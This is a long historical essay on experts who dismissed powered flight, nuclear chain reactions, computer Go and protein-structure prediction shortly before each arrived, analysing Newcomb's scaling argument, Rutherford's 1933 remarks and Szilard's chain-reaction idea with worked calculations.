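# Expert dismissals shortly before technological breakthroughs

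## What counts as a mistaken dismissal

In an unsigned editorial titled *Flying Machines Which Do Not Fly*, published on 9 October 1903, *The New York Times* guessed that mathematicians and mechanics, working continuously, might produce a machine that really flew in one million to ten million years. Orville and Wilbur Wright flew one at Kitty Hawk, North Carolina, 69 days later, on 17 December. The title of the Experimental Aircraft Association's *365,249,931 Days Ahead of Schedule* comes from subtracting those 69 days from one million years, the newspaper's lower figure.

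The episode is one of a small set of cases in which someone with authority dismissed a technology shortly before it arrived. The four standard examples are powered flight, the nuclear chain reaction, computer programs that play the board game Go, and the prediction of a protein's folded structure from the order of its amino acids. The philosopher Toby Ord and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky have both cited flight and the chain reaction when warning against confident claims that a technology is far off. *Failures in technology forecasting?*, a reply to both, argues that these two cases are less clear than Ord and Yudkowsky imply.

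A dismissal is a public or recorded statement, by a person with standing, that a capability is impossible, far off or useless. A person has standing if others had some reason to defer to them on that subject. The Wrights' father, a bishop, held that flying was for angels, but he should not be counted because he had no standing on flight. The *Times* editorial is a borderline case, since we know nothing of what its writer understood about engines or wings. The astronomer Simon Newcomb, who published an article against the flying machine in the *Independent* on 22 October 1903, is a much better example of a mistaken expert.

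The arrival is the dated event that people take to prove the dismissal wrong. It may be an idea, a first demonstration or practical use. A dismissal is mistaken if the arrival contradicts the claim as the speaker worded it.

### Four kinds of dismissal

Some speakers say that a thing is impossible in principle because a law of nature, or something they treat as one, forbids it. Robert Millikan, the physicist who led Caltech, made this kind of claim about atomic energy. In 1927 a bishop jokingly proposed that physicists and chemists stop work for ten years. Millikan was furious, and answered that the creator had put "some foolproof elements into his handiwork" and that humanity was powerless to do any titanic physical damage. Badash, Hodes and Tiddens (1986), in *Nuclear Fission*, point out that he was arguing from good data. Measurements of atomic masses showed that only the heavy elements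 would release energy by breaking up, and these make up less than one per cent of all matter. He overlooked the energy available from fusing light elements, and he did not consider how much material one per cent of the minable crust is. Because a claim of this kind has no time limit, one working example at any date refutes it.

Other dismissals say only that a thing is impossible with present means. Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of his day, told the British Association in September 1933 that anyone who hoped to use atomic energy "with the means at present at our disposal and with our present knowledge" was talking moonshine. Newcomb set a similar limit when he ruled out any practicable flying machine made from "known substances, known forms of machines, and known forms of force", a sentence that Scientific American's *Atwood and his St. Louis-New York Flight* quoted against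 him a few years later. A later discovery does not refute a claim like this, because one has to show that the means already available would have worked. Newcomb's claim fails that test fairly clearly, because the Wrights flew on wood, cloth and a petrol engine. Rutherford has a better defence, because nobody knew of nuclear fission, the splitting of a heavy nucleus in two, until December 1938.

A dismissal can also accept that a technology will arrive but place it far in the future. William Worby Beaumont, a British automotive engineer, said in January 1900 that the present generation would not fly. That implied a wait of a few decades, but the Wright brothers flew less than four years later. In 1924 the biochemist J. B. S. Haldane thought that people would eventually release useful amounts of nuclear energy, but only after they had travelled to the moon. His forecast gave no date, but it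 can still be tested because it put two events in order. Nuclear energy came first, by more than a quarter of a century.

Some experts accept that a capability is possible but dismiss it as useless. Just before fission was discovered, H. C. Dickinson, who ran the heat and power division of the US National Bureau of Standards, classed the use of atomic energy as "possible, but unattainable practically" because particle accelerators wasted so much power. Lord Kelvin told a newspaper in 1902 that no aeroplane would ever be "practically successful". On 10 December 1903, a week before Kitty Hawk, the *Times* advised Samuel Langley, the head of the Smithsonian Institution, whose flying machine had failed twice over the Potomac, that there were "more useful employments" for a man like him; Futility Closet's *Pie in the Sky* (2011) reprints the passage. Only practical use can show that such a dismissal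 was mistaken, and that may come years after the first demonstration.

Actual dismissals often mix different kinds of claim. The October editorial put flight as much as ten million years away, but the writer got that number by supposing that a bird with rudimentary wings needs a thousand years to become able to fly easily, and a bird with none ten thousand, then multiplying both by a thousand for no stated reason. He added that somebody would first have to change the relation between weight and strength in materials, which, if taken seriously, makes the claim closer to "impossible". He also joked about the test pilot wearing a cork jacket to keep warm in the upper atmosphere. The ten million years are probably mockery, and treating them as an estimate is generous to the writer, though what he believed is clear enough.

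Rutherford's case is also mixed, but because reporters recorded his speech differently. In the version that *The Times* of London printed the next morning, reproduced by Today in Science History, he called the energy from breaking down atoms "a very poor kind of thing" and said that anyone expecting a source of power from it was talking moonshine. That version does not limit the claim to the means available at the time. A press cable in the Otago Daily Times' *Splitting of the Atom* (1933) reported him as saying that experiments had already disposed of the hope. The same speech can therefore count as a careful statement about 1933 or as a flat denial, depending on which report one reads.

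### Forecasts and verdicts

All of these statements are forecasts about what people will or will not achieve, so only time can test them. A verdict on a claim is a judgement that a reported result is false, which anyone with access to the evidence can test at once. The history of flight has well-known examples of both, and they are easy to confuse.

In the autumn of 1905 the Wright brothers wrote to a French army captain, Ferdinand Ferber, describing recent flights near Dayton, including one of almost 18 kilometres in about 18 minutes. A Paris motoring paper published the letter. Scientific American replied on 13 January 1906 with a sceptical article, *The Wright Aeroplane and Its Fabled Performances*. The magazine asked why no local newspaper had noticed the flights, when the American reporter "comes down the chimney when the door is locked in his face", and why the brothers would offer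 the machine to France before their own government. On 10 February the *New York Herald* wrote that the Wrights were "either fliers or liars", as quoted by Science 2.0.

The magazine then wrote to the witnesses. The Wrights had named seventeen men who had seen them fly, and eleven answered its questions. On 7 April, twelve weeks after the first article, Scientific American's *The Wright Aeroplane and Its Performances* (1906) treated the flights as fact, including one of 24½ miles the previous October.

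The January article was not a prediction, because the Wrights had already been flying for two years. The editors faced a surprising claim and inventors who would not show their machine, so they asked for proof and accepted it when it came. They misjudged evidence that already existed, and we can learn very little from that about whether experts can see a technology coming. Verdicts of this kind therefore do not count as mistaken dismissals.

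### Measuring lead time

Lead time is the time between a dismissal and the technology's arrival. It makes these stories striking, but it is much less precise than it looks, because someone has to choose which event counts as the arrival.

Rutherford spoke on 11 September 1933. The next day, Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had recently fled Germany, was crossing a London street when he thought of a nuclear chain reaction, in which each neutron that splits an atom frees more neutrons to split others. The American Nuclear Society's *Anniversary* gives that date, though historians dispute the exact day. If the idea counts as the breakthrough, the lead time is about one day. If the breakthrough is the discovery of fission, when Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann in Berlin found barium among the products of irradiated uranium, the lead time is five years and three months. Wattenberg (1993),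 in *The Birth of the Nuclear Age*, counts nine years to the first working reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started under a Chicago grandstand on 2 December 1942. Since Rutherford was talking about a source of power, one could also fairly require a power station, and the first of those came in the 1950s.

The one-day figure is the weakest of these, though it is the most quotable. Szilard had only an idea and knew of no element that would behave as he needed, so he had not yet disproved the claim about usable energy. The closeness of the dates is also less of a coincidence than it seems, because Szilard took the remark as a personal challenge, and the dismissal therefore helped to bring about its own refutation.

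The date of the first flight also depends on the definition. EAA dates it to December 1903 by requiring a flight to be manned, heavier than air, powered, controlled and repeatable. Without the last two criteria, Clément Ader's steam-powered hop in France in 1890, some fifty feet long and less than a foot off the ground, may qualify. In that case, Newcomb's article in the *Independent* was already wrong when it appeared thirteen years later. However, Newcomb's sentence about known substances referred to flying "long distances", and the longest flight at Kitty Hawk lasted under a minute. The 24½-mile flight of October 1905, two years after his article, fits his words better.

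Secrecy complicates judging dismissals in Go. AlphaGo, a program from the Google-owned laboratory DeepMind, beat the European champion Fan Hui five games to nil in October 2015, according to *Computer Go*. The public learned of the win on 27 January 2016, when Silver and Hassabis (2016) announced the program in *AlphaGo*. Anyone who said between those dates that such a win was a decade away was forecasting something that had already happened. Scientific American's *How the Computer Beat the Go Master* records that many people did expect it to take that long. In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, and most people date the breakthrough from that match.

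A short lead time is also a poor measure of how wrong a forecast was. Wei's *Notch one more for computers* quotes an estimate from a *New York Times* article of July 1997, just after a computer had beaten the world chess champion, that "It may be a hundred years" before a machine beat humans at Go. In 2014 Rémi Coulom, who wrote the Go program Crazy Stone, told *Wired* that a win without a handicap was "maybe ten years" away. The Lee Sedol match came more than eighteen years after the first forecast and less than two years after the second, yet both forecasts were too long by about the same factor, a little over five.

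### The four standard cases

| Case | Speaker and field | Dismissal | Kind | Arrival | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Powered flight | Simon Newcomb, astronomy | 22 October 1903 | Impossible with present means | The Wrights' flight, 17 December 1903 | 56 days |
| Chain reaction | Ernest Rutherford, nuclear physics | 11 September 1933 | Impossible with present means | Szilard's idea, 12 September 1933 | 1 day |
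| | | | | Fission, December 1938 | 5 years 3 months |
| | | | | First reactor, 2 December 1942 | 9 years 3 months |
| Computer Go | Rémi Coulom, computer science | 12 May 2014 | Possible but distant | Fan Hui match, October 2015 | 17 months |
| | | | | Lee Sedol match, March 2016 | 22 months |
| Protein structure | No one speaker | No agreed date | Possible but distant | AlphaFold's results, November 2020 | Not measurable |

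According to *They Wouldn't Believe*, Newcomb carried such weight that arguments like his made Americans slow to believe reports that the Wrights had flown. Rutherford was dismissing a use of work from his own laboratory at Cambridge, where two colleagues had split lithium nuclei with a machine the year before. Coulom's remark comes from a *Wired* article that the American Go E-Journal's *Wired Magazine on "The Mystery of Go"* (2014) reported the day after publication. It is barely a dismissal, because he added that he did not like to make predictions. The protein case has no famous quotation to compare with the date of the breakthrough, and rests on how surprised biologists were when AlphaFold, another DeepMind program, did so well in a blind test of prediction methods.

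The table does not show why these people were wrong. Rutherford and Coulom, for example, knew their subjects about as well as anyone alive.

Four cases cannot show how common such failures are. That requires a base rate, the share of all dismissals of a given kind that turn out wrong within a stated time. It also requires checking for selection, or how the list was gathered. A collector who wants a striking number will take the latest dismissal and the earliest arrival date, and will leave out the experts who said "never" and were right. Where forecasters gave probabilities, one can check their calibration, which is good if events they rated at 10 per cent happen about one time in ten.

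Two kinds of sceptic matter when considering what these cases imply for doubts about AI. A capability sceptic doubts that AI will soon be able to do some stated thing, much as Newcomb doubted the aeroplane. A risk sceptic doubts that capable AI would cause a catastrophe, whatever they think it will be able to do. Among the physicists, Millikan, who thought creation was foolproof, is the closest to a risk sceptic, but he is not one of the standard cases.

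## Powered flight: a scaling law mistaken for a limit

Simon Newcomb explained his doubts about powered flight most fully in *Is the Airship Coming?*, which *McClure's Magazine* published in September 1901, two years before the Wrights flew. He declined to answer the title's question with a plain yes or no because he knew that earlier philosophers had called things impossible that later happened. He instead treated flight as a problem in the strength of materials. The engine, machinery and wings all weigh something, and the builder has to find a combination that can lift its own weight.

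If two flying machines are identical except that one is twice as large in every dimension, the larger weighs eight times as much but has only four times the wing area, so each square foot of wing must carry twice the load. Newcomb reckoned that engine power would rise more than fourfold but less than eightfold, so a bigger engine would not make up the difference. Making the parts thinner would save weight but leave them too weak. He thought animals followed the same rule, since the most common flyers are small insects and the largest, the condor, is said to fly with difficulty after a heavy meal. He concluded that the first successful flyer would be "the handiwork of a watchmaker" and would carry nothing heavier than an insect.

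The geometry is correct, and the Wrights had seen its effects as boys. In 1878 their father brought home a toy helicopter made of cork, bamboo and paper and driven by rubber bands. They built copies of it, and the larger they made them, the worse they flew. In *The Wright Brothers' Aeroplane*, Wright and Wright (1908) recalled that they did not yet know that a machine of twice the dimensions needs eight times the power. They got discouraged and went back to kites.

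### What doubling costs

Newcomb compared weight with wing area and left out speed. The lift of a wing is

L = ½ρv²SC

where ρ is the density of the air, v the speed of the wing through it, S the wing area, and C a number that depends on the wing's shape and its angle to the air. In level flight lift equals weight. If every dimension doubles, L has to rise eightfold while S rises fourfold, so v² has to double, and the larger machine must fly about 1.4 times as fast. Its drag also rises eightfold if the shape stays the same. Power is drag times speed, so the larger machine needs about 11 times the power, somewhat more than the Wrights' figure of eight.

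By Newcomb's reckoning, the enlarged engine gives less than eight times the power, so it falls short by a factor of at least 1.4. But the power needed for each pound of machine rises only with the square root of its length, so a machine a hundred times as long needs ten times as much power per pound. Any given engine and design will have a largest size that can fly, but a better engine or wing raises that limit, and the equation does not fix it at the weight of an insect or at any other weight.

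Engines were improving fast, as figures in Chanute (1904), a survey of the field by the American engineer Octave Chanute, show. Henri Giffard's steam engine, which drove a balloon in 1852, weighed 154 pounds per horsepower with its fittings. The one that Clément Ader put in a flying machine in 1897 weighed about seven. The two figures may not include the same parts, but a twentyfold gain in power per pound would be enough to fly a machine some 400 times as long, if its structure could bear the strain.

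Strength is the harder problem. When a machine doubles in size, the load on each strut rises eightfold but its cross-section only fourfold, so the stress doubles. Newcomb was right that thinner parts make this worse, but he eventually admitted that a builder could avoid the problem by changing the design. In *Side-lights on Astronomy and Kindred Fields* (1906), he reported Alexander Graham Bell's objection that a builder could escape the law by, in effect, multiplying small machines instead of enlarging one. Newcomb called this "quite true" and said that his law covered only machines built on the same model throughout. He still doubted that anyone could combine the forces of ten thousand watch-sized flyers. But after this concession, his law no longer ruled out a man-carrying machine, because such a machine did not have to be an enlarged copy of a small one.

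Newcomb's prediction about the insect was also out of date when he made it. In 1894 Hiram Maxim, an inventor who spent about $100,000 on the problem, ran an 8,000-pound steam-driven machine along a track. According to Chanute, the air carried the machine's whole weight at 36 miles an hour, and on the last test it tore up about 100 feet of the upper rail meant to hold it down. In 1896 Samuel Langley's steam-driven models made three flights of about three-quarters of a mile each and landed fit to fly again. Newcomb discussed Maxim's experiment in the 1906 book, but he took the fact that Maxim had never followed it up as a sign that the remaining difficulties were insurmountable.

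### The metal he asked for

In the *McClure's* article, Newcomb said the discovery that would give him hope was a metal so light and rigid that a sheet 20 metres square and 1 millimetre thick would be as stiff as a board and weigh no more than a ton. The metal also had to be strong enough to make a light but powerful engine.

Such a sheet has a volume of 20 × 20 × 0.001, or 0.4 cubic metres. At 1,000 kilograms, its density would be 2,500 kilograms per cubic metre. Aluminium has a density of about 2,700, so an aluminium sheet of that size would weigh about 1,080 kilograms. Count Zeppelin had built an airship frame from aluminium the year before, so builders already had a material very close to Newcomb's weight requirement.

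A sheet's resistance to bending increases with the cube of its thickness, so a pine board 20 millimetres thick is 8,000 times as stiff as a 1-millimetre sheet of the same pine. Steel is about 20 times as stiff as pine, so a 1-millimetre metal sheet could match the board only if the metal were about 400 times as stiff as steel. Aeroplanes fly even though no metal found since comes close to that stiffness.

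They can do so because stiffness depends on a structure's shape as well as its material. The Wrights put one cloth-covered wing above another and joined them with upright struts and diagonal wires. When the air pushes the wing tips up, it squeezes the upper wing lengthwise and stretches the lower one, while the wires stop the frames between the struts from leaning over. As in a bridge truss, the distance between top and bottom helps the structure resist bending, so its parts can be thin. The cloth only has to hold the air. Wright and Wright credited the idea of the double wing to Francis Wenham, with improvements by John Stringfellow and Chanute.

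Newcomb even mentioned the right materials. In *Side-lights on Astronomy and Kindred Fields*, he explained how a moving plane gets its lift and said that the plane might be "a thin sheet of metal or a cloth supported by wires". He seems to have thought of the cloth as a substitute for a flat plate, and never considered what a deep frame could do.

### The machine that flew

The Flyer of December 1903 weighed about 750 pounds with its pilot, and its best flight covered 852 feet in 59 seconds. It is usually listed with an engine of about 12 horsepower and a wing area of 510 square feet. Newcomb's metal sheet would have had an area of about 4,300 square feet, more than eight times the Flyer's wing area.

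| Machine | Weight | Wing area | Engine | Weight per horsepower | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maxim, 1894 | 8,000 lb | 4,000 sq ft | 363 hp | 22 lb | Lifted against its upper rail, then broke |
| Ader, 1897 | 1,100 lb | 270 sq ft | 40 hp | 27 lb | French army stopped the money because of poor balance |
| Wright Flyer, 1903 | 750 lb | 510 sq ft | about 12 hp | about 62 lb | Flew 852 ft |

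The Wrights had by far the weakest engine of the three, and carried more than twice as much weight per horsepower. Part of the gain came from the wings. Newcomb had worked with a flat plane. Around 1900, Chanute reported in his article *Experiments in Flying* that the German engineer Otto Lilienthal had shown that curved wings gave three to seven times as much support at small angles as flat ones. By Newcomb's arithmetic, a fourfold increase in support makes up for two doublings in size.

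But the published tables of air pressure were unreliable. The brothers' 1901 glider lifted far less than they had calculated, and Wilbur began to doubt the whole enterprise. They then built two testing machines and measured nearly fifty wing shapes at angles from 0 to 45 degrees, in steps of 2½ degrees, for a total of roughly 900 readings. The brothers wrote that their own tables made designing the wings easy.

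The brothers argued for months over the propellers, because marine engineers had no theory of the screw for them to borrow. The brothers worked out their own by treating a propeller as a wing travelling in a spiral. Their first pair turned 66 per cent of the engine's power into useful work, about a third more than Maxim or Langley had managed. They had planned for a 600-pound machine with an eight-horsepower motor, but the motor turned out to be more powerful, so they added 150 pounds to strengthen the wings and other parts. Newcomb had understood that a builder must trade weight against strength and power, but he had assumed that no builder could do so successfully.

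Balance was the remaining problem, and the Wrights approached it with a scaling argument of their own. Lilienthal had steadied his gliders by shifting his body. A pilot has only so much weight and can move it only so far, while the forces that upset a machine grow with the size of its wings and the strength of the wind, so the method would fail on larger machines. The brothers decided to twist the wings instead, because the correcting force then grows along with the disturbance. They used the effects of size, which Newcomb had cited to rule out a whole class of machines, to choose a mechanism that would still work on larger ones.

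### The article of October 1903

Newcomb repeated the scaling law in his *Independent* article, published fifteen days after Langley's full-sized machine fell into the Potomac. He used a new example, which a newspaper reprinted in *The Prospects for Flying*. An inventor makes a tiny machine that can fly round a room carrying a button. He doubles it in every dimension, and it can carry two or three buttons, but never more than four. Newcomb asked whether a machine of any size could carry a man on this principle, and thought one might "well hesitate" before saying yes.

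Newcomb also raised an objection about landing, reprinted in Futility Closet's *Second Thoughts* (2024). The owner of an aeroplane would be "darting through the air at a speed of several hundred feet per second", held up only by that speed. If he slowed down, he would begin to fall, and once he stopped, he would fall "a dead mass". Newcomb did not think any inventor had proposed a convincing solution, even on paper.

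Chanute had already published one, which his assistants had tried in gliders at his camp on the sand dunes of Lake Michigan in 1896. They copied the sparrow, which throws its body back as it nears the street, turns its wings almost square to its path, and drops lightly once the air has slowed it. Chanute wrote that they tried this "with misgivings", but nobody sprained an ankle. Newcomb's speed was also much too high, because he was thinking of a small flat plane, ten feet square, which would have to move very fast to carry a man. The Flyer had larger, curved wings. On its longest flight it flew at about 44 feet per second through the air, but at only 14 over the ground because of a 20-mile-an-hour headwind.

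Newcomb also believed that any engine failure would be fatal, because he imagined that a machine without power would simply drop. But it can glide down. One of Chanute's gliders descended only about one foot for every six it travelled forward. Gliding was still dangerous, and by 1899 it had killed both Lilienthal and the English engineer Percy Pilcher.

Oddly, the landing objection depends on speed, which his scaling argument left out. In the 1906 version he stated that, for a plane at any given tilt, one can calculate a speed at which it will bear any required weight. That relation undid his limit, but he used it only to argue that flying was dangerous for the pilot.

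In the *Independent* article, Newcomb also called it "quite likely" that people in the twentieth century would see natural forces that let them fly between continents faster than a bird, according to Today in Science History's *Simon Newcomb Quotes*. He was hoping for a discovery in physics, perhaps some control over gravity. By 1906 he had weakened "quite likely" to "not impossible", although the Wrights had flown 24½ miles the autumn before.

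His best-known sentence, about "known substances" and "known forms of force", is harder to date than people usually assume. Today in Science History cites it from the 1906 book *Side-lights on Astronomy*. According to the book's preface, the chapter comes mainly from the *Independent* and partly from *McClure's*. The *McClure's* article does not contain the sentence, so it probably comes from the *Independent* article of October 1903. If he added it later, he was denying the possibility of powered flight after it had already been achieved. Another remark often attributed to him, that flight by machines heavier than air is "unpractical and insignificant, if not utterly impossible", has no known source.

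Newcomb based this argument on his view that, historically, people almost never solve a problem that defeated their predecessors unless someone discovers an agency those predecessors had never imagined. He compared flight with squaring the circle. The comparison is poor, because mathematicians had proved that the circle cannot be squared with ruler and compass, whereas birds already fly. Petrol engines were driving airships round Paris in 1901, so the light petrol engine belonged among his known forces and was not the new agency he required.

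### Arguments from birds and from Langley's failure

Langley's machine went into the river on 7 October 1903 with his assistant Charles Manly aboard. The next day, The New York Times' front-page report *Flying Machine Fiasco* (1903) called it "a complete failure". The *Times* editorial followed a day later.

Apart from its mock arithmetic, *Flying Machines Which Do Not Fly* accepts that Langley's mathematics was probably right, but argues that no workshop can build a machine exactly as calculated, and that in a flying machine the smallest error is too much. This would be a serious worry for a machine that had to fly without correction. The Wrights let the pilot correct the machine's flight, and made nearly a thousand glides in the autumn of 1902 to learn how.

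The writer's second argument was that birds took many generations to evolve their flying muscles, so the scientist was wrong to think he could match them by "a single act of creative genius", and with worse materials. The writer added that living matter helps the process along, since a bird that wants to fly keeps trying until it can, while a machine only obeys natural laws. Natural selection does not work through such efforts, and its pace has little bearing on how fast an engineer can work. Evolution has to wait for useful variations to appear, whereas the Wrights could choose which wing shapes to compare and discard a bad one in an afternoon.

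The editorial also relied heavily on one launch. *The Failure of Langley's Aerodrome*, a comment from the time, called the newspapers' reaction more regrettable than the accident, since no scientist succeeds in every experiment. Chanute thought the launching gear had caused both this failure and the second, on 8 December, and that neither proved the machine worthless. But he judged from newspaper photographs that it was an enlarged version of the 1896 models, which would necessarily make it very frail. If he was right, Langley had built the same model on a larger scale, which Newcomb's law gives reason to avoid.

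Joseph LeConte, a geologist at the University of California, had made a more careful argument from birds fifteen years earlier, in 1888. A newspaper reprinted its core from Popular Science's *A Flying Machine*. LeConte reasoned that no flying animal weighs much more than fifty pounds, although natural selection has had ages to produce a heavier one, and that animals are far more efficient than any machine we can hope to build. He thought a flying machine with its fuel and engineer must weigh at least 300 or 400 pounds, and concluded that a true flying machine was physically impossible.

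The argument is valid, so one of its premises must be wrong. LeConte's third premise was about right, since the Flyer weighed 750 pounds. The second was weak because an animal has to grow, feed and repair itself, and muscle gives limited power for its weight. Chanute noted that the men who cranked a French airship by hand in 1872 weighed about 2,000 pounds per horsepower, compared with seven for Ader's steam engine. Birds produce far more power for their weight than men at a crank, but LeConte had no grounds for assuming that engines could never outperform birds.

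To his credit, LeConte softened his conclusion in the 1890s, after Langley published measurements of how much weight a moving plane could support. The measurements were not very good, and the Wright brothers later judged many of Langley's conclusions about small angles "little better than guess-work". Newcomb wrote after the same results had been published and Langley's models had flown, but he still argued that a man's 150 pounds of dead weight might be an insurmountable obstacle.

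### What the engineers expected

People who were building and testing machines saw a different problem, which was keeping them stable. Chanute studied past failures before beginning his own experiments, and concluded that stability would be the main obstacle once a light enough motor existed. He later explained the failures of Maxim, Ader and Langley in the same way. Newcomb hardly mentioned balance, apart from remarking that a machine lacks the brain and nerves that work a bird's wings.

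Around 1900 Chanute wrote that it was "not at all improbable" that some experimenter would fly about a mile with a motor "within a year or so". He was too hopeful, since the first powered flights came some three years later and the longest covered less than a sixth of a mile. The Wrights did not fly a mile until 1904. Chanute was also wrong about how it would happen. He wanted machines that balanced themselves automatically, but the Wrights deliberately built one that the pilot had to balance. He expected a long chain of experimenters, each getting a little further than the last, and saw no reason to think that one or two people would do it. The two Wright brothers did, using a wing structure they had partly taken from him.

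## The chain reaction: one route ruled out, another not yet seen

Newcomb was wrong about what his law of size ruled out. Rutherford's calculation about atomic energy was sound and still is, but it covered only one way of getting energy from atoms, and Fermi's team used another.

In 1932, Rutherford's colleagues John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton split lithium with protons, or hydrogen nuclei. When a proton entered a lithium nucleus, the nucleus split into two helium nuclei, which flew apart with about 17 million electron volts (MeV) of energy. An electron volt is the energy a proton gains in crossing one volt, and even the most energetic chemical reactions release only a few at a time. At the meeting where Rutherford spoke in September 1933, the two men described a machine that could give each proton 0.7 MeV, according to *Atomic Transmutation* (1933) in *Nature*. A proton that hit a nucleus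 therefore released about 24 times the energy used to accelerate it.

But hardly any protons hit. In a lecture of January 1936, which Badash and colleagues summarise, Rutherford went through the problem again, and the success rate was about one proton in 100 million. At that rate, a 0.7 MeV machine gives roughly this result:

Energy spent: 100,000,000 × 0.7 MeV = 70,000,000 MeV

Energy released: 1 × 17 MeV = 17 MeV

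The experimenter uses about four million times as much energy as the reactions release. The energy used heats the lithium, but electricity can produce heat without an accelerator.

Protons miss because the nucleus is a tiny part of the atom and its positive charge repels them. They also lose energy to the electrons they pass and nearly always stop before they reach a nucleus. Rutherford's colleagues had known for years how rare such hits were. In 1925 Patrick Blackett photographed about 420,000 tracks of alpha particles (fast helium nuclei) in nitrogen and found eight disintegrations (Kragh 2012, *Rutherford, Radioactivity, and the Atomic Nucleus*).

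Ernest Lawrence, who was building accelerators at Berkeley, responded to the 1933 speech that the problem was "purely a matter of marksmanship". But nobody can aim at a single nucleus, and one proton in 24 would have to hit just to break even on energy. Faster protons hit more often, but they take more energy to accelerate. Each reaction needs its own proton from the machine, so a larger machine would lose more energy as well as release more.

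### What Rutherford said

How wrong Rutherford was depends on which version of his words one accepts. *Advent calendar #23* (2011), a post on a physics blog, quotes *The Times* reporting him as saying that "on the average we could not expect to obtain energy in this way". He was talking about protons, and in this version he made no mistake. The better-known "very poor kind of thing" may be the *New York Herald Tribune*'s wording, since Today in Science History cites both newspapers.

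According to *Nature*, Rutherford warned that hopes of getting power from atomic transmutations were "the merest moonshine". That wording has no time limit and covers fission, so the first reactor refuted it nine years later. However, the warning directly follows a passage about particle streams from high-voltage machines, and many readers in 1933 would have assumed it referred to those.

The version of Rutherford's statement that is limited to present means and present knowledge holds only with both limits. Anyone could buy uranium and graphite, the main materials of the first reactor, in 1933, although Fermi's team needed them much purer than anyone had made them by then. Physicists also did not yet know that uranium could split.

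The most damaging version comes from the 1939 biography of Rutherford by Arthur Eve, a physicist who had worked with him, which a note in Szilard's *Reminiscences* (1968) quotes. Rutherford said that physicists could not control atomic energy well enough for it to have commercial value, and added, "I believe we are not likely ever to be able to do so." This forecast covered all future physics, and it was badly wrong. The *Reminiscences* puts these words beside the speech but does not say that he spoke them there.

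Rutherford was clearly pessimistic in 1933, but he probably did include a time limit, because he had included one in 1914 and did so again in 1936. In August 1914 a reporter from the *New Zealand Herald* asked him about the atomic bombs in *The World Set Free*, a new novel by H. G. Wells. In the article, *Radio Activity*, he called them a dream of the future, because neither extreme heat nor extreme cold had changed the rate at which radioactive atoms gave off energy. He added that such a bomb did not seem possible at the moment. That April he had told the US National Academy of Sciences that the idea did not "at present seem at all promising", and in the 1936 lecture he again limited his assessment to how things stood "at the moment".

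### How a chain reaction grows

Szilard recalled reading the same novel in 1932 and taking it as fiction, until newspaper reports of Rutherford's speech set him thinking. His chain reaction needed an element that emits two neutrons for each one it absorbs, and enough of it in one place.

A neutron has no electric charge, so nuclei do not repel it and electrons barely slow it down. It travels through matter until a nucleus absorbs it or it escapes. In a large enough lump, nearly every neutron therefore hits a nucleus, compared with one proton in 100 million.

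Physicists still had no efficient way to produce neutrons. They made them by firing alpha particles at beryllium, which was as wasteful as firing protons at lithium. In 1936 Rutherford said that slow neutrons opened up new possibilities, "if only a method could be found" of producing them in quantity with little energy. Szilard's idea was such a method, because each reaction would supply the neutrons for the next, and the experimenter would only have to start the first one.

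Suppose that each neutron splits one nucleus and releases two neutrons, and that none are lost. One neutron becomes two, then four, then eight, and after n generations there are 2ⁿ. A kilogram of uranium-235, the kind of uranium that splits most easily, contains

(1,000 ÷ 235) × 6.02 × 10²³ ≈ 2.6 × 10²⁴ atoms

and 2⁸¹ is about 2.4 × 10²⁴. After roughly 80 doublings, a single neutron has therefore led to the splitting of the whole kilogram. Most of this happens at the very end, since ten doublings earlier only about a thousandth of the uranium has split. In nearly pure metal a generation takes about a hundred-millionth of a second, so the whole process takes less than a millionth.

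In a real lump, some neutrons escape, and atoms absorb others without splitting. Physicists use k for the average number of neutrons from one splitting that go on to split another nucleus, so one neutron becomes kⁿ after n generations. The reaction dies out if k is below one, runs steadily if k is exactly one, as in a reactor, and grows if k is above one.

Size matters because neutrons appear throughout the lump but escape only through its surface. A larger lump has less surface relative to its volume, which is the geometry behind Newcomb's law, so a smaller share of the neutrons escapes. The critical mass is the amount at which k reaches one.

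### When Szilard had the idea

The usual date of 12 September 1933 depends on Szilard's memory. When he told the story on tape around 1960, he said only that it happened at about the time of the September meeting. BBC's *A Point of View* dates it to October, and notes that Szilard told the story twice and that in one version the idea came to him immediately. UC San Diego's *Szilard and the Idea of a new bomb* puts the crossing near the corner of Southampton Row and High Holborn, but says nobody knows the exact spot.

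Badash and colleagues describe a sequence of events that would rule out the usual date. In their account, Szilard first went to Cambridge with a different scheme, in which alpha particles would knock protons out of light elements and the protons would split lithium into more alpha particles. Both steps almost always fail. With Blackett's rate for the first and Rutherford's for the second, k would be less than a trillionth. Rutherford was so annoyed that he complained to the first person he met in the corridor, and Szilard told a friend that Rutherford had thrown him out of his office. Badash and colleagues think this may have turned Szilard's attention to neutrons.

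Rutherford was speaking in Leicester on 11 September, so a meeting in Cambridge and a change of mind by the next day are hard to believe. The first firm date for the idea is probably 12 March 1934, when Szilard applied for a patent. The idea could therefore have come between a day and six months after the speech.

### From beryllium to uranium

Szilard still needed a suitable element, and his first candidate was beryllium. According to the published masses, a beryllium nucleus weighed slightly more than the two helium nuclei and one neutron it could break into, so the breakup seemed to release energy. He thought a neutron might be needed to trigger it. But the physicist Hans Bethe later discovered that the published mass of helium was wrong. By modern figures, the pieces outweigh the beryllium nucleus by about 0.0017 atomic mass units, so breaking it up requires energy. Because the breakup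 produces two helium nuclei, any error in the mass of helium counts twice, and a figure only about two parts in ten thousand too low is enough to make the breakup appear to release energy.

The March 1934 application described how a neutron chain reaction would behave, including the critical size. It also named uranium and thorium as elements heavy enough to release energy by breaking up. Szilard was right about uranium, but for a poor reason. He cited its emission of alpha particles, which shows that it can lose energy by breaking up, but not that a neutron will split it or that the split will release more neutrons. The full 1935 specification also relied on clusters of two or four neutrons that nobody had shown to exist. He assigned the patent to the British Admiralty to keep it secret, and the public did not see it until 1949.

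Other physicists had good reason to be unimpressed by a chain reaction without a known fuel. Blackett told Szilard that he would have no luck with "such fantastic ideas in England". Szilard wanted to hire someone to test all 92 elements. The chemist Chaim Weizmann tried but failed to raise the £2,000 this required. A complete survey would have included uranium, so it might have found the neutrons years earlier.

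In the summer of 1934, Szilard borrowed radium from a London hospital. He and T. A. Chalmers, a physicist there, showed that the radium's gamma rays release slow neutrons from beryllium. Beryllium had failed as a fuel, but it was a useful source of neutrons. By December 1938 Szilard had also ruled out indium, and he asked the Admiralty to withdraw the patent.

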